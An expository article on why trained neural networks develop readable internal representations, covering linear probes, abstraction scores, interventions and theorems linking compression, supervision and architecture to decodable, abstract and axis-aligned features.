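# Why trained neural networks develop readable internal representations: compression, supervision and architecture as explanations

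## What makes a network readable, and three explanations for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a passage of text into an output such as a category label or a prediction of the next word. It does this in stages called layers. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (2026), a layer takes a vector x to σ(Wx + b). It multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of further weights b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of the result. Each coordinate of the layer's output is called a neuron. A layer with a thousand neurons therefore produces a vector of a thousand numbers for every input, which researchers treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. This vector is the layer's representation of the input.

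Engineers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the targets in the training data. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. The activity of the inner layers affects the loss only through the output, and the loss has no term for whether a person could understand that activity. Very different inner activity can also produce the same output. For example, suppose a layer computes h = Wx, with no nonlinearity, and the next layer multiplies h by a matrix V. If we replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹, where R is any rotation, every activity vector h becomes Rh, so each neuron now responds to different things. The output VR⁻¹RWx still equals VWx, so the loss does not change.

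Researchers regularly find familiar variables inside trained networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that takes the activity at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and predicts whether the statement the model has just processed is true. The classifier reaches 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies. Researchers have not settled why such structure appears. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem why networks represent some variables in such a simple form but not others.

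The three candidate explanations attribute readability to the network's limited resources (compression), its training targets (supervision) or its construction (architecture). How well each one works depends on what "readable" means, and the word covers at least four properties of how a network represents a variable. The variables of interest are mostly latent ones, such as shape or colour, that the raw input does not list separately. A variable is decodable if a simple tool can recover it from the network's activity. It is abstract if changing it moves the activity in the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. It is axis-aligned if its direction lies along a single neuron's axis. It is causally used if later layers use it to produce the output.

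### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, the usual tool for decoding. They froze a trained network, collected the activity h of one layer on many inputs, and fitted a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from h, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They compared the probe to a thermometer because fitting it does not change the network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, they fitted probes to predict the object in a picture. The error rate was 99% from raw pixels, 77% at the eighth of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% at the last, and it fell at almost every block.

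The final layer feeds a linear classifier, so the loss directly trains that layer to make the categories linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard the separability of earlier layers as a by-product. They also point out that no layer can add information about the input beyond what the pixels already contain, but the format of that information improves with depth. They illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same image data. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

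A probe result holds for one variable at one place in one network. Lee and colleagues recount the case of OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. Anyone who had tried only the black-and-white labels might have concluded that the network kept no simple record of the board. A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen layer.

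### Shape and colour in three neurons

A stricter standard than decodability comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had to switch between two sets of rules without any cue. They called a variable abstract if a linear decoder fitted on some experimental conditions still worked on conditions left out of the fitting.

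Take a layer of three neurons and a set of images that vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), the setting that Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse. Averaging the activity over many images of each combination gives four mean vectors. Let them be

- red square (2, 2, 0)
- red circle (0, 2, 0)
- blue square (2, 0, 0)
- blue circle (0, 0, 0)

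For each colour, the shape direction is the square's vector minus the circle's, which is (2, 0, 0) for both red and blue items. Yang and colleagues define the abstraction score as the cosine of the angle between the red and blue shape directions, u_red · u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖). Here it is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, the maximum. The colour direction, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to the shape direction, so the representation is also disentangled.

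Now move the blue square and leave the other means alone. The table compares the original position with two others.

| | Original | Blue square shifted | Blue square moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for blue square | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Shape direction among red | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Shape direction among blue | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Abstraction score | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
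| Error on blue items of a shape probe fitted on red items | 2% | 16% | 50% |

Shape can be decoded in every column, because a probe that adds neuron 1 to neuron 3 gets a mean of 2 for squares and 0 for circles. But a probe fitted only on red items uses neuron 1 alone, since neuron 3 doesn't help separate red squares from red circles. In the last column, neuron 1 is inactive for both blue squares and blue circles, so this probe can't tell them apart.

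The error figures come from an approximation that Yang and colleagues derive. It assumes that the spread of blue items along the probe's direction is roughly normal, with standard deviation s, and that the experimenter recentres the probe on the midpoint of the blue items. The probe's error is then about Φ(−‖u_blue‖ α / 2s), where α is the abstraction score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses s = 0.5. For a given separation between blue squares and blue circles, the score determines how well a probe carries over from one colour to the other.

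Yang and colleagues trace the loss of abstraction to an interaction between the variables. Any four means are the sum of an overall average, a part S that flips sign with shape, a part that flips sign with colour, and a part I that flips sign when only one of shape and colour changes (their "exclusive or", or XOR). The shape direction is 2(S + I) among red items and 2(S − I) among blue ones. When S and I are orthogonal, the cosine between these two directions is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖². In the original arrangement I is zero, so the cosine is 1. In the last column S is (½, 0, ½) and I is (½, 0, −½), so ν is 1 and the cosine is 0.

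A lower score can be useful. The original four means form a flat square, and no linear probe can separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. Once the mean for blue squares moves out of the plane, a linear probe can make that split and every other. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that moderate distortions, like the one in the middle column, keep good transfer across conditions while making all the splits decodable. They saw both properties together in the monkeys' neurons. Trained networks often have intermediate scores too. When Yang and colleagues tracked an image network during training on pictures of simple 3D shapes, its score moved up and down and levelled off well below 1.

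Brain recordings also show that one of the two properties can change during learning without the other. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the accuracy of shape decoding did not change significantly as monkeys learned, but decoders fitted on one set of stimuli became better at decoding shape when tested on another.

Axis alignment, where each variable has its own neuron, is a further property. In the original arrangement, neuron 1 carries only shape and neuron 2 carries only colour. Rotating the four means by 45 degrees in the plane of these neurons changes the shape direction to roughly (1.4, 1.4, 0) and the colour direction to (−1.4, 1.4, 0), so both neurons respond to both variables. The abstraction score is still 1, and a linear probe does exactly as well as before, because its weights can rotate too. But the rotation makes a great difference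 to someone who inspects the network neuron by neuron. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to a single variable. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, argue that nothing is special about giving each factor its own neuron, and they leave axis alignment out of their definition of disentanglement. They also use "abstract" more narrowly than Yang and colleagues, for variables that are linear and roughly orthogonal to one another, whereas the abstraction score tests only whether one variable's direction stays parallel across contexts.

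### Variables the network uses, and steps a person can follow

A variable can be decodable and still play no part in the network's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained networks on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement, and then probed them for tense on sentences with and without past-tense main verbs. For one network design, probe accuracy was 82.8% after this training and 82.9% after training on an equal amount of ordinary data, where chance was 50%. Their probe had a hidden layer, so these results are not strictly linear. In a synthetic version of the experiment, probes decoded properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were noise with respect to the task.

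Lee and colleagues therefore separate claims about how a representation forms from claims about how the network uses it, and hold that only an intervention can support a claim about use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common interventions. Amnesic probing deletes the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In the original shape-and-colour arrangement, this means setting neuron 1 to zero. Activation patching copies the relevant part of the activity from an input that has the property into the network's processing of an input that lacks it. If the output changes, that is evidence that the network uses the variable, though deletion may also damage neighbouring variables. An unchanged output is weak evidence against this, since the same information may reach the output by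 another route.

A computation is readable if a person can follow its steps from variable to variable up to the answer. Finding a variable that the network causally uses shows only that a representation is readable. Interpretability researchers describe the steps of a computation as a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or variables and the edges show how information flows between them. They give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction in the activity that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not establish that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or explain how the model computes whether to refuse.

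### Compression, supervision and architecture

On the compression account, scarcity makes a network reuse its parts. The scarcity may come from a small number of neurons, from regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights) or from a tendency of gradient descent to settle on simple solutions. One shape detector that serves both red and blue items takes less capacity than two separate ones. In the worked example, the original means fit in two dimensions, while both altered versions need three. Compression therefore most naturally explains readability in the sense of abstraction, though reusing parts might also make computations easier to follow. But a compact description need not match a human concept. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls the belief that it will "explanatory optimism" and treats it as a prior assumption that can fail for a given model. Scarcity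 can also make a network harder to read through superposition, in which the network stores more variables than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Supporters of the supervision account attribute readable representations to the training targets. Vafidis and colleagues consider a system that must answer many yes-or-no questions about the same hidden quantities, where each question asks on which side of a boundary those quantities fall. If the evidence is noisy, an accurate probability for one question determines how far the best estimate lies from that boundary, and the distances from enough boundaries determine its position. A network that answers all the questions well must therefore represent the estimate's coordinates in some form, and a linear probe can recover them if the network uses a common output function. The theory assumes only that the system performs the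 tasks well, regardless of how it learned them, so it may extend to training on next-word prediction. The account applies most directly to decodability, and also to abstraction when the questions are numerous and varied enough. It has more trouble explaining the tense experiment, where the network did not need to keep the variable for its task.

The architecture account attributes readable representations to the network's building blocks. Since rotating a linear layer leaves the loss unchanged, the loss alone cannot favour a solution in which variables line up with neurons. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately can favour such a solution, and so can an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Either gives the layer a privileged basis, a set of directions unlike the others. The account therefore applies most naturally to axis alignment, but it may also extend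 to abstraction, because Yang and colleagues found that the choice of nonlinearity affects abstraction too. In networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, the final score depended more on the geometry of the inputs and less on that of the targets than in networks with a smooth S-shaped function.

All three accounts can be true of the same network. The targets may set which variables the network represents, while its capacity limits how many directions it uses to represent them and the nonlinearity determines how those directions align with the neurons. In the linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved exactly, inputs and targets jointly set the final abstraction score, and extra layers raised it whenever the targets were more abstract than the inputs.

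### Structure from the data or from the measuring tool

Before crediting any of these causes, an experimenter has to rule out that the structure was already in the input. Red squares and red circles may differ by much the same pattern of pixels as blue squares and blue circles do. The raw images then have a high abstraction score, and the network only has to preserve it. In the linear theory of Yang and colleagues, inputs with no interaction part lead to a perfect final score whatever the targets are. Untrained layers can also make information easier to decode. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a handwritten-digit network before training it, and the random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Language inputs often have structure from earlier training. Ravichander and colleagues started their networks from pretrained word embeddings, vectors that already encode a good deal about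 each word. With random embeddings instead, tense decoding in one network fell from 82% to 61%, so most of what the probe had found above chance did not come from the task under study.

The other possibility is that the measuring tool supplied the structure. A flexible enough probe can learn to compute a variable from a layer's output, in which case a high score reflects the probe's own learning. The standard check, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to train the probe on a second task with random labels, which it can only learn by itself, and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real variable. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. In labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers and more selective, which is one reason to keep probes simple. Interventions need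 similar care. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses.

Geometric measures also need baselines. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal, and Lee and colleagues report that this weakened earlier claims about orthogonal concept directions in language models. Right angles between the directions for shape and colour are therefore poor evidence of disentanglement in a layer with thousands of neurons. An abstraction score near 1 is less likely to arise by chance, because two unrelated directions in such a layer would have a cosine near 0, but it can still come from the input.

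## Proofs that the training objective produces readable representations

A sceptic can object that the structure found in any trained network came from the inputs or the probe. A proof can counter this objection by deriving the structure from stated assumptions about the task and the training, but it applies only to networks that meet those assumptions. Most of the proofs rely on the fact that accurate probabilities from a classifier contain more information than yes-or-no answers, often enough to work out the values of the latent variables behind an input.

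### Recovering coordinates from probabilities

The multi-task theorem of Vafidis and colleagues concerns a hidden point x* in a space of D latent variables. For D = 2, the coordinates could be the size and brightness of an object. The system receives t observations, each produced by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x* and then applying a function f. This function can mix the coordinates as thoroughly as a photograph does, and the only condition on it is that different points give different observations. Each task i is a yes-or-no question about x*, and the correct answer is "yes" if c_i · x* > b_i, where the unit vector c_i is perpendicular to a flat boundary and b_i sets the boundary's offset.

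Each training label is either "yes" or "no", but the same kind of noisy evidence sometimes comes with one label and sometimes with the other. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is lowest when the output equals the probability of "yes" given the evidence. The theorem assumes that the system outputs exactly these probabilities.

Leave f aside for a moment. The best estimate of x* is the average μ of the measurements, and given those measurements x* is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction. If μ lies at a signed distance k from a boundary, the probability of "yes" is Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ always increases, we can invert it and read the distance off the probability:

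k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability of "yes")

Each distance gives one linear equation, c_i · μ = k_i + b_i. If there are at least D tasks and their vectors c_i span the space, only one point satisfies all the equations. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several masts. Stacking the vectors c_i as the rows of a matrix C, and writing Z for the system's internal state and g for the function that turns Z into the output probabilities, they obtain

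μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [ (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(g(Z)) + b ]

Suppose D = 2 and the boundaries of two tasks are the coordinate axes, so C is the identity matrix and both offsets are zero. Let σ/√t be 0.2 and the outputs be 0.84 and 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Multiplying by 0.2 gives distances of about 0.2 and 0, so μ is about (0.2, 0). With only the first output, we would know μ's first coordinate but not its second. A third task with a diagonal boundary, c = (0.71, 0.71), would add no new information. The point (0.2, 0) lies about 0.14 from that boundary, so a system that is right about the first two tasks must output about 0.76 for the third.

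Restoring f does not change the argument. Because f never maps two different points to the same observation, it destroys no information, so the best achievable probabilities are the same with or without it. The theorem therefore applies even when the latent variables are not visible in the input's geometry, unlike cases where a network merely preserves structure already in the pixels. The theorem does not address how hard it is for a network to learn to undo f.

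### Noise, output functions and unused directions

The argument fails without noise. If σ/√t is 0.02 instead of 0.2, points at distances 0.2 and 0.4 from a boundary both get a probability that equals 1 to more than twenty decimal places. With no noise, the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the formula for k multiplies zero by infinity. The two axis-aligned tasks would then determine only the point's quadrant. More evidence has the same effect as less noise, since σ/√t shrinks as t grows. The proof works for Laplace noise and heavy-tailed t-distributed noise as well as Gaussian noise, because it requires only that different distances give different probabilities.

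So far the result shows only that μ is some function of Z. For a linear probe to find μ, the output function g has to resemble Φ, as the logistic sigmoid does. The sigmoid of z is close to Φ(0.5886z), so Φ⁻¹(g(Z)) is almost a multiple of Z, and μ is approximately a linear function of Z. In the example, a sigmoid output of 0.84 corresponds to a state of 1.66. Multiplying by 0.5886 and then by 0.2 gives 0.195, where the exact answer is 0.199. If the output function were instead g(z) = Φ(z³), the state would have to hold the cube root of each scaled distance to produce the same probabilities. The state would still encode the position, but a linear probe would recover it with systematic errors. This part of the result therefore depends on the choice of output function as well as on the targets.

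The theorem's last claim is that the directions that decode different latent variables become orthogonal if the boundaries are random and far more numerous than the variables. The angles between these directions depend on the matrix CᵀC, which approaches a multiple of the identity when the boundaries face all directions evenly. With only two tasks, whose boundaries are perpendicular to the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the decoding directions for the two coordinates are about 129 degrees apart. Thousands of tasks would leave that angle unchanged if they repeated these two vectors in equal numbers.

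Real networks are never exactly optimal, so for them the formula becomes a least-squares estimate. Vafidis and colleagues expect the estimate's error to fall roughly as 1/√N with the number of tasks N, provided that the errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero. Independence is doubtful when all the tasks share one hidden layer, because a fault in that layer distorts many outputs at once.

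A more basic limit is that the proof constrains only the part of the activity that reaches the outputs. One network that Vafidis and colleagues trained to test their theory had 64 hidden neurons and 24 tasks, so its hidden activity could vary along at least 40 directions without affecting the answers. If activity along those directions varied with the exclusive-or of two latent variables, the layer's abstraction score would fall, but a probe that used the right directions would still work perfectly. The theorem therefore guarantees that the variables are decodable, but it guarantees abstraction only for the combinations of neurons that feed the outputs.

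The theorem also assumes that the task boundaries are flat in the latent variables, or curve gently compared with the noise. A linear probe recovers those variables and linear combinations of them. The theorem does not guarantee that it can recover the same points' angle and distance from the centre, even if people prefer to describe them that way. Vafidis and colleagues list the assumption that the world factorises in this way as a limitation, and note that a coarser description may suit some tasks better.

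### Identifiable up to a linear transformation

Statistics has similar results, called identifiability results. A quantity inside a model is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. Hidden activity never meets that standard, since we can rotate a linear layer without changing the outputs, but it can meet a weaker one. Roeder and colleagues (2021) showed that the representations of models trained on the same distribution must be linear transformations of each other, and Vafidis and colleagues relate their theorem to this result.

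For networks with a softmax output the reason takes a few lines. Let such a network assign output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden layer's d-dimensional activity for input x, and g(y) is a vector of weights that belongs to y. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and some reference output y₀ is then f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). Suppose a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every input. For each y,

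f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If the outputs are varied enough that d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we can solve these equations for f(x), and the solution is a fixed matrix times f′(x). The argument therefore assumes equal probabilities and sufficiently varied outputs. It doesn't refer to shape, colour or any other variable in the world, so it explains why the two networks' representations are linearly related but doesn't show whether a person could read either of them.

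Reizinger and colleagues (2024) relate a network's internal activity to the world by making assumptions about how the data are generated. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) restate their theorem in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The theorem assumes that each input has a vector z of latent variables on the surface of a sphere, that the latent vectors of each class cluster together, and that an unknown nonlinear process turns z into an image. An encoder with as many output dimensions as there are latent variables feeds a linear classifier. If the two together reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the encoder's activity is a linear function of z.

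Class labels can pin down variation within a class because the classes overlap, which plays much the same role as noise in the multi-task theorem. An unusually wolf-like dog has a slightly higher probability of being a wolf, and the exact probability carries information about where it lies among the dogs. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that their members scatter around their centres v_a and v_b according to the same distribution, the spherical counterpart of the normal. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class a over class b are then κ(v_a − v_b) · z, where κ measures how tight the clusters are. A softmax classifier's log-odds are linear in the encoder's activity. For the two to agree over enough classes, the activity must be linear in z.

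A linear transformation can still mix the variables. Suppose the latent variables are size s and brightness b, and two neurons respond with n₁ = s + b and n₂ = b. A linear probe recovers size exactly, as n₁ − n₂, and the representation is also abstract. But the directions for size and brightness are only 45 degrees apart, and neuron 1 responds to both. Klindt and colleagues point out that almost every linear transformation mixes variables in this way. The exceptions only reorder or rescale them. To recover the single variables, they also assume that only a few latent variables are active at a time, which allows an algorithm to search for the mixture's sparse components. They cite an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues (2015) in which people picked the odd word out of lists of related words drawn from single dimensions of word vectors. Average accuracy was 57% with the original vectors and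 71% after conversion to a sparse code.

These identifiability theorems rest on strong assumptions about the data. Klindt and colleagues note that real networks probably represent many more variables than they have dimensions, while the theorem requires the two numbers to be equal. Some variables also don't vary along a straight line. Lee and colleagues report that language models lay out the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction corresponds to "later in the week". And a network that can tell a blue triangle beside a red square from a blue square beside a red triangle must represent more than a sum of single attributes, because both scenes contain the same four attributes.

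### Next-token prediction

A language model's training task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model this task using hidden yes-or-no concepts. In their model, a context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender. The open concepts take values at random according to the probabilities of the language, and the full set of values determines the next token, here "king" or "queen". Each set of values gives a different token, so some pairs of tokens differ in just one concept.

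The network has the same softmax form as before, with f(x) for the context and g(y) for the token. For a pair of tokens,

ln [p(king) / p(queen)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Jiang and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the log-odds of a concept are the same for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, and in every context that leaves the concept open. The differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) then have the same inner product with every such context's vector. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors, and they are parallel once those directions are removed. This gives the well-known regularity that the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman".

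The assumption on the log-odds is demanding because it suits statistically independent concepts, and in real text gender is not independent of profession or rank. When concepts depend on each other, Jiang and colleagues can show only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The assumption also covers pairs that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", their model gives both "man" and "woman" a probability of zero, so the true ratio between them is undefined and no amount of data can determine the ratio that the network learns. If male and female are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the differences have no component in the directions that the theorem covers.

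Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that parallel directions appeared even when they drew the probabilities at random, so matching log-odds could not be the whole explanation. Their second theorem covers gradient descent in contexts that settle the concept. If the context has already established that the ruler is male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little further by lengthening the difference between the two token vectors. Many directions would work equally well, but gradient descent ends up in one of them.

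In a small example, the context vectors are fixed at (1, 0) for a male context and (0, −1) for a female one, and (a, b) is the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". With the exponential loss that Jiang and colleagues use, this pair contributes e^(−a) + e^(−b), which tends to zero along any direction in which a and b are both positive. The difference for "king" and "queen" starts at (3, 0) and the one for "man" and "woman" starts at (0, 2), so they are perpendicular. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each coordinate grows as ln(T + e^s), where s is its initial value and T is the step size times the number of steps. At T = 10 the differences are about (3.4, 2.4) and (2.4, 2.9), and the cosine between them is 0.97. At T = 100 it is above 0.999. Both differences approach the diagonal, which is called the maximum-margin direction because it makes the smaller of a and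 b as large as possible for a given length. This direction depends only on the context vectors, which are the same for both pairs, so the two differences end up parallel.

Part of this argument holds without any latent concepts. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) also keeps the context vectors fixed and trains only the matrix that turns them into token scores. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text may contain "doctor" and "lawyer" at different frequencies, but never "run". If the network has enough dimensions to fit the data, gradient descent makes the score differences among the tokens that occur equal to their log-odds. The weights also keep growing, which lowers the probability of the tokens that never occur, and their direction approaches the one that maximises a margin. This setting has no latent concepts,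 so it doesn't imply parallel directions. In Jiang and colleagues' model, those follow from the assumption that tokens differ by concepts and that many pairs share the same contexts.

Thrampoulidis also proves that adding a small penalty on large weights, and letting the penalty shrink to zero, leads to the same maximum-margin direction. This makes it harder to separate the contributions of supervision and compression. The next-token targets determine which contexts must separate which tokens, but the single shared direction arises because gradient descent tends to settle on the solution that achieves this separation with the smallest weights, which is part of the compression explanation.

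Both of Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern the vectors for tokens, whereas most probing experiments examine the activity that a context produces. The second theorem also holds the context vectors fixed, though in real training they change along with everything else. Jiang and colleagues present it as an analysis of only one subproblem within training.

### Abstraction at the global optimum

Good performance on the task can't explain abstraction by itself, because variables can be decodable without being abstract. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves that abstraction does follow from good performance when the loss also penalizes large weights.

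Wang and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂φ(W₁x + b) for a nonlinear function φ. Its targets are the latent variables, each coded as +1 or −1, and every combination of values is equally common. The loss is the squared error plus λ₁ times the sum of the squared entries of W₁ and b, plus λ₂ times the same sum for W₂. The inputs may be unstructured, with all items orthogonal to one another, or may partly or fully share the geometry of the targets. They prove that in ReLU networks the hidden layer is abstract at every global minimum of this loss. They measure abstraction by averaging the cosines used in the abstraction score over all variables and all pairs of contexts. They also extend the result to two broad families of activation functions and to deep feedforward networks.

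The proof replaces the weights with a description of what each neuron does. Let h be the list of a neuron's inputs to the nonlinearity, with one number for each training item. The best achievable loss then has two parts. The first is the penalty on the first-layer weights needed to produce the lists h from the inputs. The second combines the error that remains when the targets are read out of the resulting activity φ(h) with the penalty on the second-layer weights. This function is not convex in the individual neurons, so ordinary methods can't certify a minimum. It becomes convex if we allow any distribution over neurons, including continuous ones, instead of a fixed number. We can then test whether a solution is optimal by checking that adding a small amount of any further kind of neuron does not lower the loss.

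We can apply this test by hand to squares and circles in red and blue. Suppose the four inputs are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and compare ReLU neurons by the useful signal they provide (the squared correlation of their activity with the shape and colour labels) per unit of first-layer penalty. A neuron that is active only for the red square has a signal of 1² + 1² = 2 and a penalty of 0.8, a ratio of 2.5. A neuron that is equally active for both squares and inactive for circles has a signal of 4 and a penalty of 1.2, a ratio of 3.3. No pattern of activity has a higher ratio, though a neuron for circles or for one colour has the same one. An optimal layer therefore consists of neurons for shape and neurons for colour, and its abstraction score is 1.

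This argument depends on the penalty. If λ₁ and λ₂ were zero, a layer with one neuron per item, whose abstraction score is 0, would fit the targets just as well. The argument also depends on each neuron having a bias, the added constant b. Without biases, the penalties of 0.8 and 1.2 would be 1 and 2, both ratios would equal 2, and a layer with one neuron per item would be as good as the abstract one. In this small case, then, abstraction depends on the targets, a preference for small weights and a feature of the architecture.

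The supervision in this theorem is also as direct as possible, since the network must output the same variables that the experimenter later looks for. Wang and colleagues do not cover the case in which the targets depend on the latent variables in a more complicated way. Their proof shows that the hidden layer arranges these variables in parallel directions, even though the targets require only that they be decodable.

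### From optimal networks to real ones

These theorems describe the end point of training. Vafidis and colleagues assume exact probabilities. The results of Reizinger and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues hold at a global minimum, but do not guarantee that gradient descent will find one. In Thrampoulidis's setting, no finite network can reach the lowest possible loss, because a softmax cannot output a zero. Yang and colleagues solve for how representations change during training in linear networks.

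The result's restriction to the last layer is a more serious limitation for language models. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues analyse, the context vector multiplies the token vectors directly, and only the last layer's activity enters the output this way. Lee and colleagues warn that citing the result for earlier layers goes beyond what it establishes. An earlier layer on the only path from input to output must contain all the information needed for the answer, but later layers can decode almost any format, so the loss does not force the earlier layer's format to be linear.

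The experiments that Lee and colleagues survey mostly find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers, whereas one would expect it in the last layer if the output formula were its main source. For sentiment and toxicity, linear probes are most accurate and linear interventions most effective in the middle layers, and both decline towards the end. In a 28-layer model, probes and interventions for hallucination, refusal, flattery and several other traits worked best at the fifteenth layer. Probes for dates and geographical positions stop improving about halfway through. The survey's examples of nonlinear structure come most often from the last layer, where some models represent numbers along a spiral during addition.

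This pattern doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover variables that determine the odds of the next token. A trait like sentiment influences a whole passage but often makes little difference to the next word. The last layer may represent such traits less linearly so that it can encode the next token's odds. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has derived it from the training objective. Lee and colleagues cite work by Skean and colleagues (2025) on why intermediate layers often provide better general-purpose representations, but still consider the prevalence of linear structure in those layers an open problem. The extension by Wang and colleagues covers networks with more than one hidden layer, but it concerns feedforward networks, and language models use a different architecture.

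Two further studies in the survey suggest that accurate prediction is not enough to produce linear structure inside a language model. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a single linear map could convert a model's representations of countries into those of their capitals, but that no such map worked well from companies to their chief executives, although the model had learned both kinds of fact well. Merullo and colleagues (2025) linked the difference to frequency, finding that linear maps tended to appear for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training text. None of the theorems above predicts this, because in each of them a network that gives the right probabilities represents rare and common facts in the same way.

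## Arguments that compression produces readable representations

Many different patterns of internal activity can produce the same accurate outputs, and Wang and colleagues needed a penalty on large weights to prove that a network's activity takes an abstract form. Supporters of the compression account think such penalties are the main cause of readability. They argue mainly by counting what a network would have to store.

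Suppose objects vary in shape, colour and size, and each attribute has ten possible values. A network that stores every combination needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 entries, while one that stores each attribute separately needs 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. A fourth attribute with ten values would raise these numbers to 10,000 and 40.

More tasks increase the saving. Suppose each task is to give every object a score, which is the sum of separate contributions from its shape, colour and size. Each new task then adds 1,000 entries if the network stores combinations, but only 30 if it stores attributes. With ten tasks the totals are 11,000 and 330, so the saving has grown from 970 entries to 10,670. A network that stores attributes can also score a kind of object that was absent from its training, provided each of the object's attribute values appeared in other training objects. These gains depend on the tasks,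 however. If the scores were random numbers, a network would need about 1,000 entries per task however it represented the objects.

The count shows that storing attributes separately takes few entries, but the compression account also assumes that the network's most compact code is one a person can read. Number the values of each attribute from 0 to 9, and let a be an object's shape, b its colour and c its size. A network could store the last digit of a + b, the last digit of b + c, and c itself. This code also takes 30 entries and identifies every object, but none of the three numbers carries shape or colour by itself. The code would be inefficient for the tasks above, because the contribution of shape would depend on all three numbers. If the scores were instead sums of contributions from these three numbers, the scrambled code would be the more compact one. Compression favours whichever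 variables make the tasks simple, and people can read those variables only if they use them too.

### Where the pressure comes from

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize each stored entry, so the pressure to compress must arise in some other way. A shortage of neurons can't explain the low dimensionality measured in two image classifiers. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many independent directions the activity varies along within each class of images. The estimate was around ten, although many of the classifiers' layers had thousands of neurons, and doubling the number of neurons in each layer of one classifier hardly changed it. Width may matter more in networks that track far more variables, but there a shortage of neurons can also lead to superposition.

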